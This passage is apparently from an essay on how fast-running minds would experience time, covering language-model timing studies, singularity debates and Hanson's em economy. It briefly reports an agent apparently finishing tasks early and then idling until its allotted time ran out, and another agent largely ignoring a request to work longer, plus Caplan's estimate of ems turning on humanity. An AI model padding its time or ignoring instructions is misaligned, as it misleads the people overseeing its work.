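Both theories support what Hutter says about feeling. In a uniform speed-up, thoughts keep the same pace relative to events and the boiling egg fills the same number of frames, so neither theory predicts that anything would feel different. If the minds could see an outside world that had not sped up, the cognitivist theory predicts that it would seem to drag, at least to a mind that remembered it going faster. A mind that had always run fast would find its own pace normal. Mogensen makes this point about hummingbirds and emulated brains, to whom time presumably seems to pass neither quickly nor slowly.

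The paper also describes a case in which tiny probes record the brain activity of a woman called Simone throughout her life. After her death, people use the recording to simulate her life many times, at clock speeds so different that one run finishes in under an hour and another takes decades. Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that all these lives would feel exactly alike from the inside, but denies that they must contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain. For example, each instant *t* in one second of perfectly constant pain can be paired with the instant 2*t* in two seconds of it. The sufferer could not tell the two instants in any pair apart, but the longer pain is surely still worse.

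An opponent might reply that every run carries out the same computation, and that programs in the standard theory of computation have an order of steps but no duration. Mogensen considers this a gap in the theory, since real thinking takes time. Either way, the dispute is about how much a life is worth. A simulated Simone who could not tell whether her run took an hour or several decades would fit Hutter's description of insiders.

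A reader of Mogensen's own summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, pointed out that raising a processor's clock speed shortens the pause between steps but doesn't make signals travel any faster. If a mind experiences nothing during those pauses, speeding it up only shortens gaps that it could never have noticed.

One proposed measure of felt time in animals is the flicker-fusion rate, the frequency at which a flashing light begins to look steady. It is about 60 flashes a second for humans, 15 for leatherback turtles and 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* reviewed measurements for more than 70 species and tentatively put the chance that the rate roughly tracks felt time, under ideal conditions, at 40 percent. The two might be linked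 because animals that act on fast-moving events could benefit from both sharper vision and more time to decide. But our own flicker-fusion rate falls in dim light, and the world doesn't seem to speed up when we enter a dark room. The measure also underrates animals that rely on other senses, such as bats.

For a software mind, having a high flicker-fusion rate would be like having a fast camera, which would deliver more images per second without making the mind think faster. The flicker-fusion rate is therefore poor evidence of how much a mind has been sped up, and a mind trying to measure its own speedup would do better to count its processing steps.

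### Can language models tell how much time has passed?

Researchers can use language models to test how well a software mind can judge time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that the text a model receives does not reveal how fast the hardware is producing it. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home computer, and the model could not tell the three cases apart.

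Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising text, and asked them beforehand how many seconds they would need. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Two small open models guessed too low, and their estimates had no significant relation to the real times. Estimates made afterwards were no better, with GPT-4o guessing 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8. In another test, the models were asked which of two tasks would take them longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task that looked harder took less time, and GPT-5 got only 2 of these right. The larger models had apparently learned how long such work takes people and based their estimates on that.

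Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, ran a much larger study of newer models on 222 tasks, from exam questions to automated research. The models could use tools, including a clock. Each agent was asked to forecast how long a task would take, to work for a set time, and, for 23 of the tasks, to estimate afterwards how long it had taken. The table gives the typical factor by which estimates missed the true time, so 1 would be perfect.

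| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Error in forecasts | Error afterwards, with time cues removed | Same, without exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.6 | about 2.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 3.8 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 2.9 | about 2.6 | 1.4 |

The agents could check a clock while working for a set time, so the first column of figures partly measures whether they followed the instruction. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. When the researchers asked the agents to work 16 times as long, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, while Astra worked 12 times as long. In 14 of 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish the task and then slept until the time was up.

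The estimates made afterwards come closest to the insider's situation. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave the agents a tool that reported elapsed time, the agents' estimates were almost exact. With only its ordinary transcript, which contained timestamps and the durations of tool calls, Sol was off by a factor of just 1.07. That factor rose to 5.4 when the researchers removed every such cue, because the agents had been inferring the time from outside evidence.

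An agent without a clock can still see how much work it has done. In a preliminary study by the same researchers, the number of events visible in the transcript correlated closely with running time for agents in Claude Code (0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and less closely for agents in Codex (0.52). *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang et al., 2025) also reports that models can use the length of a conversation to judge how long it lasted. This works only while speed stays the same. A model moved to hardware ten times as fast would produce the same transcript and give the same estimate, which would be correct for its subjective time but ten times too high as a measure of clock time.

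Negotiation experiments show the same difference between counting steps and counting seconds. Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of models negotiate the terms of a job. The models almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. With a limit of 240 to 360 seconds, they often did much better if they were told the time remaining at every turn than if they were told only the limit at the start.

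A model can have a clock and still fail to use it. Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote conversations in which a user asks about something the model has already looked up, after a short or long gap. The model should check a share price again after an hour, but not the radius of the Earth. Without timestamps, models matched human judgements about when to check no better than chance (50 percent). With timestamps, none reached 65 percent. Further training on such cases helped. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to consult a timing tool, and it finished more tasks on time when they cut its time budget by a quarter. The weakness therefore seems to come from how developers have trained these models, and a future insider need not share it.

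A model's sense of the date can also lag behind the calendar. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded whether the next word was more likely to be "was" or "will". The year at which "will" becomes more likely shows what year the model treats as the present. Across 13 models, that year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 10 months. Telling a model that it was some other year changed the year it stated in 94.6 percent of cases, but changed the year implied by its verbs in only 1.7 percent. An insider might similarly read the right date off a clock but still think, in part, as if it were an earlier year. During an explosion, it could underestimate how much had changed since its training.

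None of these experiments tested Hutter's claim directly, because none changed only a model's speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest studying time estimates on much faster hardware. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, which speeds up GPT-5.6 Sol without changing the model, would make such a test possible. Researchers could give the model the same tasks at both speeds, without time cues, and ask how long each took. If its answers were the same, it would not have noticed the speedup. The researchers could then restore the timestamps to see whether the model inferred the speedup from them.

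## Could accelerating growth look ordinary to everyone living through it?

In Hutter's sealed world, nobody notices the speed-up because the clocks speed up too. The technology writer Kevin Kelly thought that people with accurate clocks and calendars might also live through a singularity and find life ordinary. He argued this in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website The Technium that criticised Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. The essay makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that exponential curves have no point at which they suddenly turn steep. The second is that people can recognise new levels of organisation, such as language, only after reaching them.

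### Why the steep part always seems to be now

Suppose computing power doubles every two years, and someone plots the last 30 years of it with the latest value at the top of the page. The value from two years ago is halfway up, and the value from ten years ago is at 3 percent of the height. The line stays near the bottom for two decades and then rises steeply at the right-hand edge. Anyone who plotted the previous 30 years a decade earlier would have seen the same curve, with the steep part in their own time. This is because moving an exponential along by a time *c* only multiplies it by a constant, since *e*^(*k*(*t*+*c*)) = *e*^(*kc*) × *e*^(*kt*), and relabelling the vertical axis removes the constant. Kelly concluded that the singularity "is always near".

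He also relied on a chart from Kurzweil's book that plots the major events of biological and technological evolution. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next one to follow, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil's line stopped 30 years before the present, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, it seemed to put the singularity in the present day. Kelly added that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

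Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear and one has checked that the technology can keep improving. On a logarithmic time axis that counts back from today, the line can only approach today. Kurzweil used the chart only to show that the pace had increased in the past.

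He was right about this, and the chart has a further problem. Kelly treats it as another picture of exponential growth, but a steady exponential would curve on these axes. On a straight line like Kurzweil's, an event 1,000 years ago came roughly 100 years before the next one, an event 100 years ago came 10 years before the next, and an event 10 years ago came 1 year before. The gaps shrink to nothing at the present, as in a hyperbola. If Franklin had plotted the same list of events up to 1800, his line would have levelled off at gaps of about 20 years. To keep it straight, he would have had to add events from his own day that later writers leave out. He probably would have added them, because recent events look important. Hutter mentions that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a similar warning about data selection in Kurzweil's plots.

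### Smooth growth with explosive results

Kurzweil conceded that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a single event. He wrote that he had never meant a point of infinite growth. He compared the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but outsiders can hardly see what lies beyond.

He disagreed with Kelly about the consequences. The Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three doublings, and only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the internet from 10 million to 80 million. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second changed how people live.

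The number of people in the world who might want to go online made the difference, and that number has nothing to do with the shape of the curve. No point on an exponential is special in itself, but the curve passes through levels that are special for other reasons. For AI, one such level is the ability to do the work of AI researchers. A chart could show a straight line up to that level, with no sign that anything would change there.

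Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, revived the smooth-curve view in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that the takeoff had started and that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is accurate for an exponential measured in absolute amounts, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Altman also expected people to get used to each advance, so that someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a beautiful novel. He thought living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

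However, the same essay also describes growth faster than a steady exponential. Altman expected the rate of progress to keep accelerating, and considered what would happen if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month. Progress would then bend upwards even on a logarithmic chart, and future growth would no longer look like past growth.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that a calm beginning is "how exponentials work". In his view, building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would make the world look strange, but being close to building it does not. He also doubted that people had got used to current AI, and thought they mostly ignored it because they were busy. Altman had pointed out that workers adapted to the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz answered that those workers were adapting to tools, which are different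 from a system that is better than people at every job.

In July 2026 Altman went further and said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this with Kurzweil's version of the singularity, which involves an unmistakable break. In Altman's version daily life still seems normal, so people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Unless someone measures the growth, it is hard to see what would count against such a claim.

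### How late an explosion parts from an exponential

Kelly's point that a growth curve looks the same from every point along it holds only for exponentials. In most models of an intelligence explosion, growth is faster than exponential for at least part of the time, so doubling times shrink. People living through such growth could work out roughly where they are on the curve by timing the doublings.

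They might not find this easy. The table compares an exponential, *e*^*x*, with a simple hyperbola, 1/(1 − *x*), which reaches infinity at *x* = 1. Both start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate.

| *x* | *e*^*x* | 1/(1 − *x*) | Next doubling of *e*^*x* takes | Next doubling of 1/(1 − *x*) takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
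| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

If *x* = 1 is ten years away, the two curves differ by half a percent after one year and by 6 percent after three. After eight years the hyperbola is more than twice as high, and it will double again in the next year.

In practice the difference would be even harder to spot, because forecasters don't know the growth rate in advance and choose whichever exponential fits best. An exponential that matches the hyperbola at the start and at year five stays within about 6 percent of the hyperbola between those points. By year ten, when the hyperbola is infinite, the exponential has reached four times its starting value.

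Doubling times give an earlier signal than levels do. After three years the hyperbola is only 6 percent ahead of the exponential, but its next doubling will take about half as long. But growth rates are harder to measure than levels, because a small error in either of two readings can be larger than the difference between them.

World population is a real example. It was doubling about every 30 years when von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to it in 1960, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). Their formula implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. On a curve like theirs, the next doubling takes about half the time left before the curve reaches infinity, so a thousand years before that date, a doubling would have taken about 500 years. A demographer with good records could tell that 1960 was unlike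 earlier centuries, even if daily life seemed normal.

The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, but the formula still gave good predictions of population size until the 1990s. Anyone watching only the total population would have noticed the slowdown about three decades late. The predicted date was also less exact than it looked. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it had an error of five and a half years in either direction and that von Foerster had picked 13 November because it was his birthday.

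AI researchers face the same difficulty with far shorter records. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to earlier data on four measures of AI capability, then tested how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. A pair of straight lines fit best overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But on any single measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine how fast growth was. In April 2026, a one-time speedup would have looked much like the start of a continuing explosion.

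Some researchers have even interpreted similar data as showing a slowdown. One of Epoch AI's four measures was the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. METR described the growth in this measure as exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the fastest growth had already passed. The paper offered this as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of its own. Two months later, Epoch AI found that the time horizon was one of the measures that had sped up.

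Growth is still likely to follow an S-shape in the long run. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, notes that nobody knows at what point growth would slow down when AI automates AI research.

### Explosive on which scale?

All these comparisons assume that it means something for capability to double, which chess gives reason to doubt. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about a third each year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a report that chess programs improve "only linearly" could equally have announced exponential progress based on the same games.

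Hutter gives a more extreme example. Suppose a perfect chess player has intelligence *I* = 1 and programs improve steadily, with *I* = *t* at time *t*. They reach perfection at *t* = 1 and nothing dramatic happens. If we instead measure intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*), the programs keep the same ranking, but their score becomes 1/(1 − *t*), the hyperbola in the table above, which goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which a program at *t* + 0.001 is only slightly better than one at *t*.

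The better scale is not always obvious. If *I* is the share of tasks that a system gets right, then 1/(1 − *I*) is the average number of tasks per failure. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent is a small step on the first scale but a tenfold improvement on the second. An airline would care about the tenfold improvement. Ord uses a similar measure, mean time between failures, to show how a singularity can be harmless. If that time becomes infinite, the system is 100 percent reliable on tasks of that type. Ord compares this to the event horizon of a black hole, where early equations gave infinities that physicists later removed by changing coordinates. He adds that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat similarly. It could become infinite while the system still lacked other skills, such as creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

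The choice of scale also affects how to read Epoch AI's results. Its researchers worked with the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on their chart means the horizon in hours is growing exponentially, and an exponential curve means it is growing double exponentially.

Growth in computing power doesn't determine how fast capability grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, capability grows exponentially. If each equal step in capability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, capability grows linearly. They think either could be true, "or anything in-between".

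### What survives a change of scale

Many changes of scale don't affect whether growth has a singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity by a certain date. If a measure does this, so does its logarithm. (Scales with a maximum, like percent correct, are an exception.) But nobody could tell from the growth so far whether a singularity was coming, because that depends on the rest of the curve. In an example from Ord, a measure grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold, compared with threefold at a steady 10 percent a month. Yet however long the pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity. A slow stretch wouldn't rule out a singularity, since faster growth later could make up for it.

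Observers can measure whether doubling times are shrinking, but the answer depends on the scale. They can't measure whether the curve has a singularity, which depends much less on the scale.

Quantities with natural units, such as the number of chips, people or dollars, avoid part of the problem because a doubling means the same thing at any starting point. But these quantities measure what goes into AI or what people earn from it, and the dispute is about how capability relates to those inputs and earnings.

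Comparing the dates on which researchers reach each level of performance works better, as in Ord's case of research that runs ten times as fast. Suppose researchers without AI took four years to get from one level to another, and a second group with AI took five months. That is nearly a tenfold speed-up on any scale that keeps the levels in order, because relabelling a level doesn't change the date on which somebody reached it. Generation time has the same advantage because it is also a duration.

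This method requires the same progress to be made twice, once without AI and once with it. Once AI has helped research past the point that people reached on their own, there is no unaided record to compare with, so the old trend has to be extrapolated. A trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another, so the choice of scale matters again. Comparing successive steps doesn't avoid the problem. If the first step took two years and the second took one, whether progress sped up depends on the relative size of the steps. The chart of evolutionary milestones has the same weakness, since whoever draws it decides what counts as a milestone.

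### Would people recognise a new level of organisation?

Kelly considered his other argument the more important one. He wrote that a single neuron would see the growth from a few neurons to an alert mind as a slow, continuous gathering of neurons, with no moment at which a mind appeared. He thought language and writing had arrived the same way, without the people acquiring them noticing. He retold a friend's story in which a caveman at a campfire exclaims that they are all talking, and the others ask what he means by "talking" and suspect he is drunk.

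Kelly argued that people could notice the acceleration without understanding what was happening to them. "Sure, things will speed up," he wrote, "but that will only hide the real change", by which he meant a change in the rules of the game. People could have excellent charts of AI progress and still not recognize that change.

The examples of language and writing give this limited support, because both developed very slowly. Language presumably took a great many generations, and writing in Mesopotamia took several centuries to develop from accounting marks into a script that could record full sentences. Each person saw only a small part of either change, which is enough to explain why nobody noticed, whether or not a new level of organisation is invisible to those at the level below. People did notice when writing arrived quickly. In the 1820s, thousands of Cherokee learned to read within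 a few years, using a script that one of them, Sequoyah, had just invented, and they knew that it mattered. An intelligence explosion that took months or a few years would be more like the Cherokee case, at least for outsiders.

At a speed factor of 1,000, two calendar years contain 2,000 years of thinking, so a change might seem as gradual to insiders as the growth of writing did to the people who lived through it. But insiders could keep records and wake archived predecessors, which the first scribes could not.

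Kelly has a better case about concepts. The Cherokee had seen other people read, so they knew what writing was for. The cavemen in the story had no concept of talking, and even the one who noticed could say so only because he already had words. People have discussed machines that design better machines since Good's 1965 paper, so they have a concept to apply, but it could be the wrong one. If the important change is in how AI systems organise themselves, for example, people watching for a single brilliant machine might overlook it.

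When Kelly republished the essay in 2026, a reader called Michael objected that it conflated change in a quantity with change in how a system is organised. In a phase transition, the quantity can change smoothly while the organisation changes abruptly. For example, the temperature of water cooling by one degree an hour follows a straight line until 0°C, when the water turns to ice. A smooth curve can therefore have abrupt effects, much as Kurzweil had argued twenty years earlier. Kelly agreed that he had conflated the two, and added that a phase transition could come "any day now".

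## What would a fast economy of emulated minds look like to its members?

Hutter and Kelly described life during an intelligence explosion but said little about how anyone would earn a living. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, works this out in *The Age of Em* (2016) for one kind of sped-up mind, the whole-brain emulation, or "em". To make an em, engineers would scan a particular human brain, record its cells and connections, and build a computer model that responds to signals as the original did. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and that nobody can redesign them much, then applies standard economics, physics and sociology to predict how they would live.

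Ems remember being human and have human feelings. An employer can train one and make a million copies, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of the hardware. Most ems are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, and most work in virtual offices in a few very dense cities. Ordinary humans can no longer earn wages but live comfortably on their investments. According to the book's *Introduction*, the economy doubles every month or so, the typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, and the whole era may last only a year or two of calendar time. Hanson calls his conclusions about the era "educated and often weak guesses".

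### Where the growth figures come from

One of Hanson's two estimates of the doubling time comes from history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two million years of world output with three periods of steady growth, in hunting, farming and industry. According to his IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, the hunting population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population every 900 years, and the industrial economy every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The article says a week to a month, which would take a speedup of between 180-fold and 780-fold. Hanson admits that such predictions rest on a few data points and on patterns that nobody understands well.

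The other estimate uses factories. According to a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity, quality and value to the ones they contain. The economy doesn't double that fast today because workers don't multiply along with the machines. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) pointed out that a worker who already has plenty of equipment gains little from twice as much. This limit disappears once factories can make workers too. Hanson used one month as a round figure for the rest of the book.

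This growth comes mainly from factories making more hardware to run more ems, and innovation contributes less than it does today. The speed of the ems has little effect on it, because an em at 1,000 times human speed does about as much work as 1,000 ems at human speed and needs about as much hardware.

Hanson also estimates the length of the em era from history. By his count, the hunting economy doubled nine times, the farming economy doubled seven times, and the industrial economy has doubled ten times so far. If the em economy also doubles about ten times before something replaces it, and each doubling takes a month, the era would last about ten months. Hanson allows a year or two and says little about what would come next.

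### What speed costs and why ems would pay for it

A brain has an enormous number of cells working at once, each far slower than an electronic circuit. One circuit could therefore simulate many cells in turn, and a faster em would need more circuits, each simulating fewer cells. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson concluded that thinking twice as fast would cost about twice as much, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, each further gain would cost more than the last, up to a maximum speed, perhaps a billion times human speed, that ems could not exceed at any price.

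Slowing an em down cuts its cost in proportion until memory makes up most of the cost, after which slowing it further saves almost nothing. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, gives the example of two ems, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs twice the computing power, but both need the same amount of memory to hold the contents of a brain. Hanson used estimates of the brain's memory and computing power to put the slowest worthwhile speed at about one ten-billionth of human speed, with a very wide range of error. An em that had run at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

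Between these extremes, an hour of thinking costs the same at any speed. An employer pays as much for one em at 1,000 times human speed as for 1,000 at human speed, so the choice depends on what speed is good for. Hanson gives several reasons to pay for it:

- **Deadlines.** A project that takes a year at human speed would finish in an economy 4,096 times as large as the one it was planned for. At 1,000 times human speed it takes less than nine hours. Races between rival projects also reward speed.
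- **Coordination.** In a company of 341 people where every manager has four subordinates, the top three levels contain 21 managers. One em running 21 times as fast could do all their jobs, at about the same cost in hardware, and would spend less time in meetings. It would lose some time switching between tasks and would be less specialised.
- **Bargaining.** The faster side in a negotiation can out-think the slower one. Much of this gain comes at the other side's expense, which may be why Hanson lists overly fast ems among the market failures he expects.
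- **Physical control.** Human reactions take about a tenth of a second, which suits the speed at which our limbs can move. An em steering a supertanker could be slow, but one controlling a tiny machine would have to be fast. A robot body that felt natural to an em at 1,000 times human speed would be two millimetres tall.
- **Rest.** An em that sped up for its day off could be back at work in two minutes.

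Ems who often talk to each other have a reason to run at the same speed. Hanson therefore expects speeds to cluster into classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below, and expects the faster classes to have higher status.

Distance limits how fast ems can usefully run. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, about one human reaction time, so a signal can make a round trip between two humans up to 15,000 kilometres apart in that time. This distance shrinks in proportion to speed. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would need to be within 15 kilometres of each other, about the size of a city, to meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. The fastest ems would compete for hardware in the city centre.

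Hanson expects a typical speed of about 1,000 times human speed, partly because slower ems would find that their jobs changed before their careers ended, and faster ones could not meet everybody in their city. The abstract of the book's chapter *Variations* puts the typical speed within a factor of four of that estimate, or between 250 and 4,000. It adds that speeds may slowly fall during the era, as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

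### One month of growth at different speeds

Suppose the economy doubles every month and the era lasts one year. The table converts both into subjective time and adds the distance limit.

| Speed factor | Subjective time for one doubling | Subjective length of the era | Range for meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 (retired em) | 44 minutes | 8.8 hours | Anywhere on Earth |
| 1 (human) | 1 month | 1 year | 15,000 km |
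| 16 | 16 months | 16 years | 940 km |
| 256 | 21 years | 256 years | 59 km |
| 1,000 (typical em) | 83 years | 1,000 years | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | 83,000 years | 1 million years | 15 m |

A human would see the economy grow 180 times as fast as it does today, whereas a typical em would experience 83 years during a doubling that takes 15 years now. Growth is slow compared with the length of an em's life, which is what Hanson means when he says that fast ems live in a subjectively stable world. Unlike the inhabitants of Hutter's sealed world, these ems know how fast they run, because they have clocks and do business with slower minds.

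If the economy doubled every month, an em running at 180 times human speed would experience each doubling as 15 years, the same as in our economy. Slower ems would find their world less stable than ours. In his 2012 talk, Hanson said that even if the economy doubled every week, it might double only once a millennium for very fast ems, which requires a speed factor of about 52,000. A typical em would experience a weekly doubling as 19 years, which is only slightly slower growth than today's.

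In one calculation, Hanson supposes that half of the em economy's growth comes from adding more ems, so technology improves only half as fast as the economy grows. A typical em would then wait 167 years for as much innovation as we now get in 15. Even today, people don't notice much of the growth around them. Hanson told his audience that the world of 15 years earlier hadn't seemed only half as good as the present one, because "we've gotten good at making change that doesn't get in your face".

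Retired ems have the opposite experience, because they run slowly. Ageing minds become inflexible, and after a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones. Running it at a thousandth of human speed costs a thousandth as much, so it can afford to retire for as long as the civilisation lasts. Slate Star Codex gives an example in which a year at human speed costs $100 and an em has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed, a year costs 10 cents, which the em could cover forever by putting its savings in a bond paying 1 percent.

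Hanson presents this as a fairly attractive retirement, since the em gets to see how the future turns out. It would see the economy grow 4,096-fold in under nine hours. But it would have very little time to react to danger. A conflict that built up over a century of a typical em's experience would take about 37 calendar days, or 53 minutes of the retired em's time.

### Stability as a choice

The stability in the table comes from running fast, but it is also partly an economic outcome, because ems or their employers would have to choose those speeds and pay for them. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that ems would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, so that what they learned when young would stay useful. Retraining an em every few years would waste part of what its owner or clan (the other copies of the same human)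 spent on its education.

The best speed depends on how fast the economy grows. If it doubles every 15 years, as it does now, an em with a speed factor of about 7 could fit a century-long career into one doubling. If it doubled every week, the em would need a speed factor of about 5,200 and could meet only ems within 3 kilometres. If it doubled every day, which Hanson considers possible, the speed factor would be about 36,500 and the range 400 metres. At some point it would presumably be cheaper to retrain workers, or replace old ones with newly trained copies, than to crowd everybody into a few streets. Hanson's claim is therefore safest for doubling times of about a month and weaker for the shortest ones he mentions.

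If ems adjust their speed in this way, the subjective length of the era depends on the number of doublings, not on how quickly they happen. Ten doublings that each feel like a century add up to a thousand subjective years, whether the era takes ten months or ten weeks of calendar time. Hanson thought this was plenty of time for cultural and social change. An em could keep the same trade and much the same tools all its life and still see governments fall and religions split.

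### A hundred generations in one human year

Robin Hanson hopes that ems will leave humans and their property alone, much as workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings. His colleague Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book *The Age of Em* for Econlib (2016), argued that the difference in speeds makes this less likely. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of turning on humanity, he put the chance in one human year at around 40 percent, because ems live through millennia in that time.

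The calculation assumes about 100 em generations in a year, because 1 − 0.995^100 is 0.39. That would fit 3,000 subjective years with a new generation every 30 years. At 1,000 times human speed and 25 years per generation, there would be 40 generations and the risk would be 18 percent. At the same speed, if a generation means a century-long career, there would be ten generations and the risk would be 5 percent. Over a two-year era, Caplan's own figures give a risk of 63 percent.

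In a second Econlib post, Caplan argued that the risk per generation would probably rise, because within a few generations the ems would have their own identity and social network, while humans would still own most of the wealth and contribute nothing. But Hanson suggests that the institutions that protect retired ems could also protect humans, since both are slow, idle and easy to rob. A working em who supported seizing human property would weaken the rules it would need after it retired.

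In his reply, Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson said that he had offered a "reasonable hope" and not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the era ended. He didn't dispute the arithmetic. Caplan noticed this, and asked in a rejoinder on Econlib whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why. His general point holds whatever the exact figure. A society that is stable from one generation to the next can still be dangerous for slower people who depend on it, since they are exposed to many generations' worth of risk in a short time. (Caplan didn't expect this disaster himself. He thought that humans would copy only the most docile people, so that ems would pose no serious threat.)

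### Would fast researchers end the era at once?

Other critics thought the era would end almost as soon as it began. Hanson answered a version of this objection on Overcoming Bias. In that version, a million ems, each a hundred times as good as the average AI researcher, work at a million times human speed. The world has so far had about a thousand average researchers at any one time, so progress would be a hundred billion times as fast. The ems would do three centuries of work on ordinary AI in a tenth of a second, and something smarter would then replace them.

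Hanson had several replies. A million ems at a million times human speed cost as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. The same method would speed up research in most other fields, so AI would not pull far ahead of the rest of the economy. Copies of a star researcher would not all be stars, because outstanding records owe much to luck and a good match with the problem. Finally, extra researchers bring diminishing returns. In the cases people have measured, Hanson wrote, progress rises roughly as the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers make twice as much progress.

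The era would still be very short under the square-root rule. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, which would reduce three centuries of work to a little over eight hours. The rule may also be wrong for speed, since it describes what happens when more people work at once, not when the same people work faster. Slate Star Codex also objected to the evidence. The book cited a study of government spending on agricultural research to support its claim that more funding brings much less than proportionate progress, but private research often shows larger returns.

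The argument about cost is stronger, but cost would only delay the research project. Hanson's mature economy has many billions of ems and perhaps trillions. A trillion ems at 1,000 times human speed would be a workforce a thousand times as large as the project needs, so by then somebody could afford it.

The last claim is that AI and the rest of the economy would advance together. Hanson estimated that, at past rates of progress in AI, ordinary AI was about three centuries away, or twenty doublings of the economy. If ems arrived halfway, ten doublings would remain, which would take ten months. Studying emulated brains might cut that to five months. If half of growth came from adding ems rather than innovating, it would take twenty months instead of ten. All these figures depend on the three-century estimate.

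### Would growth stay steady?

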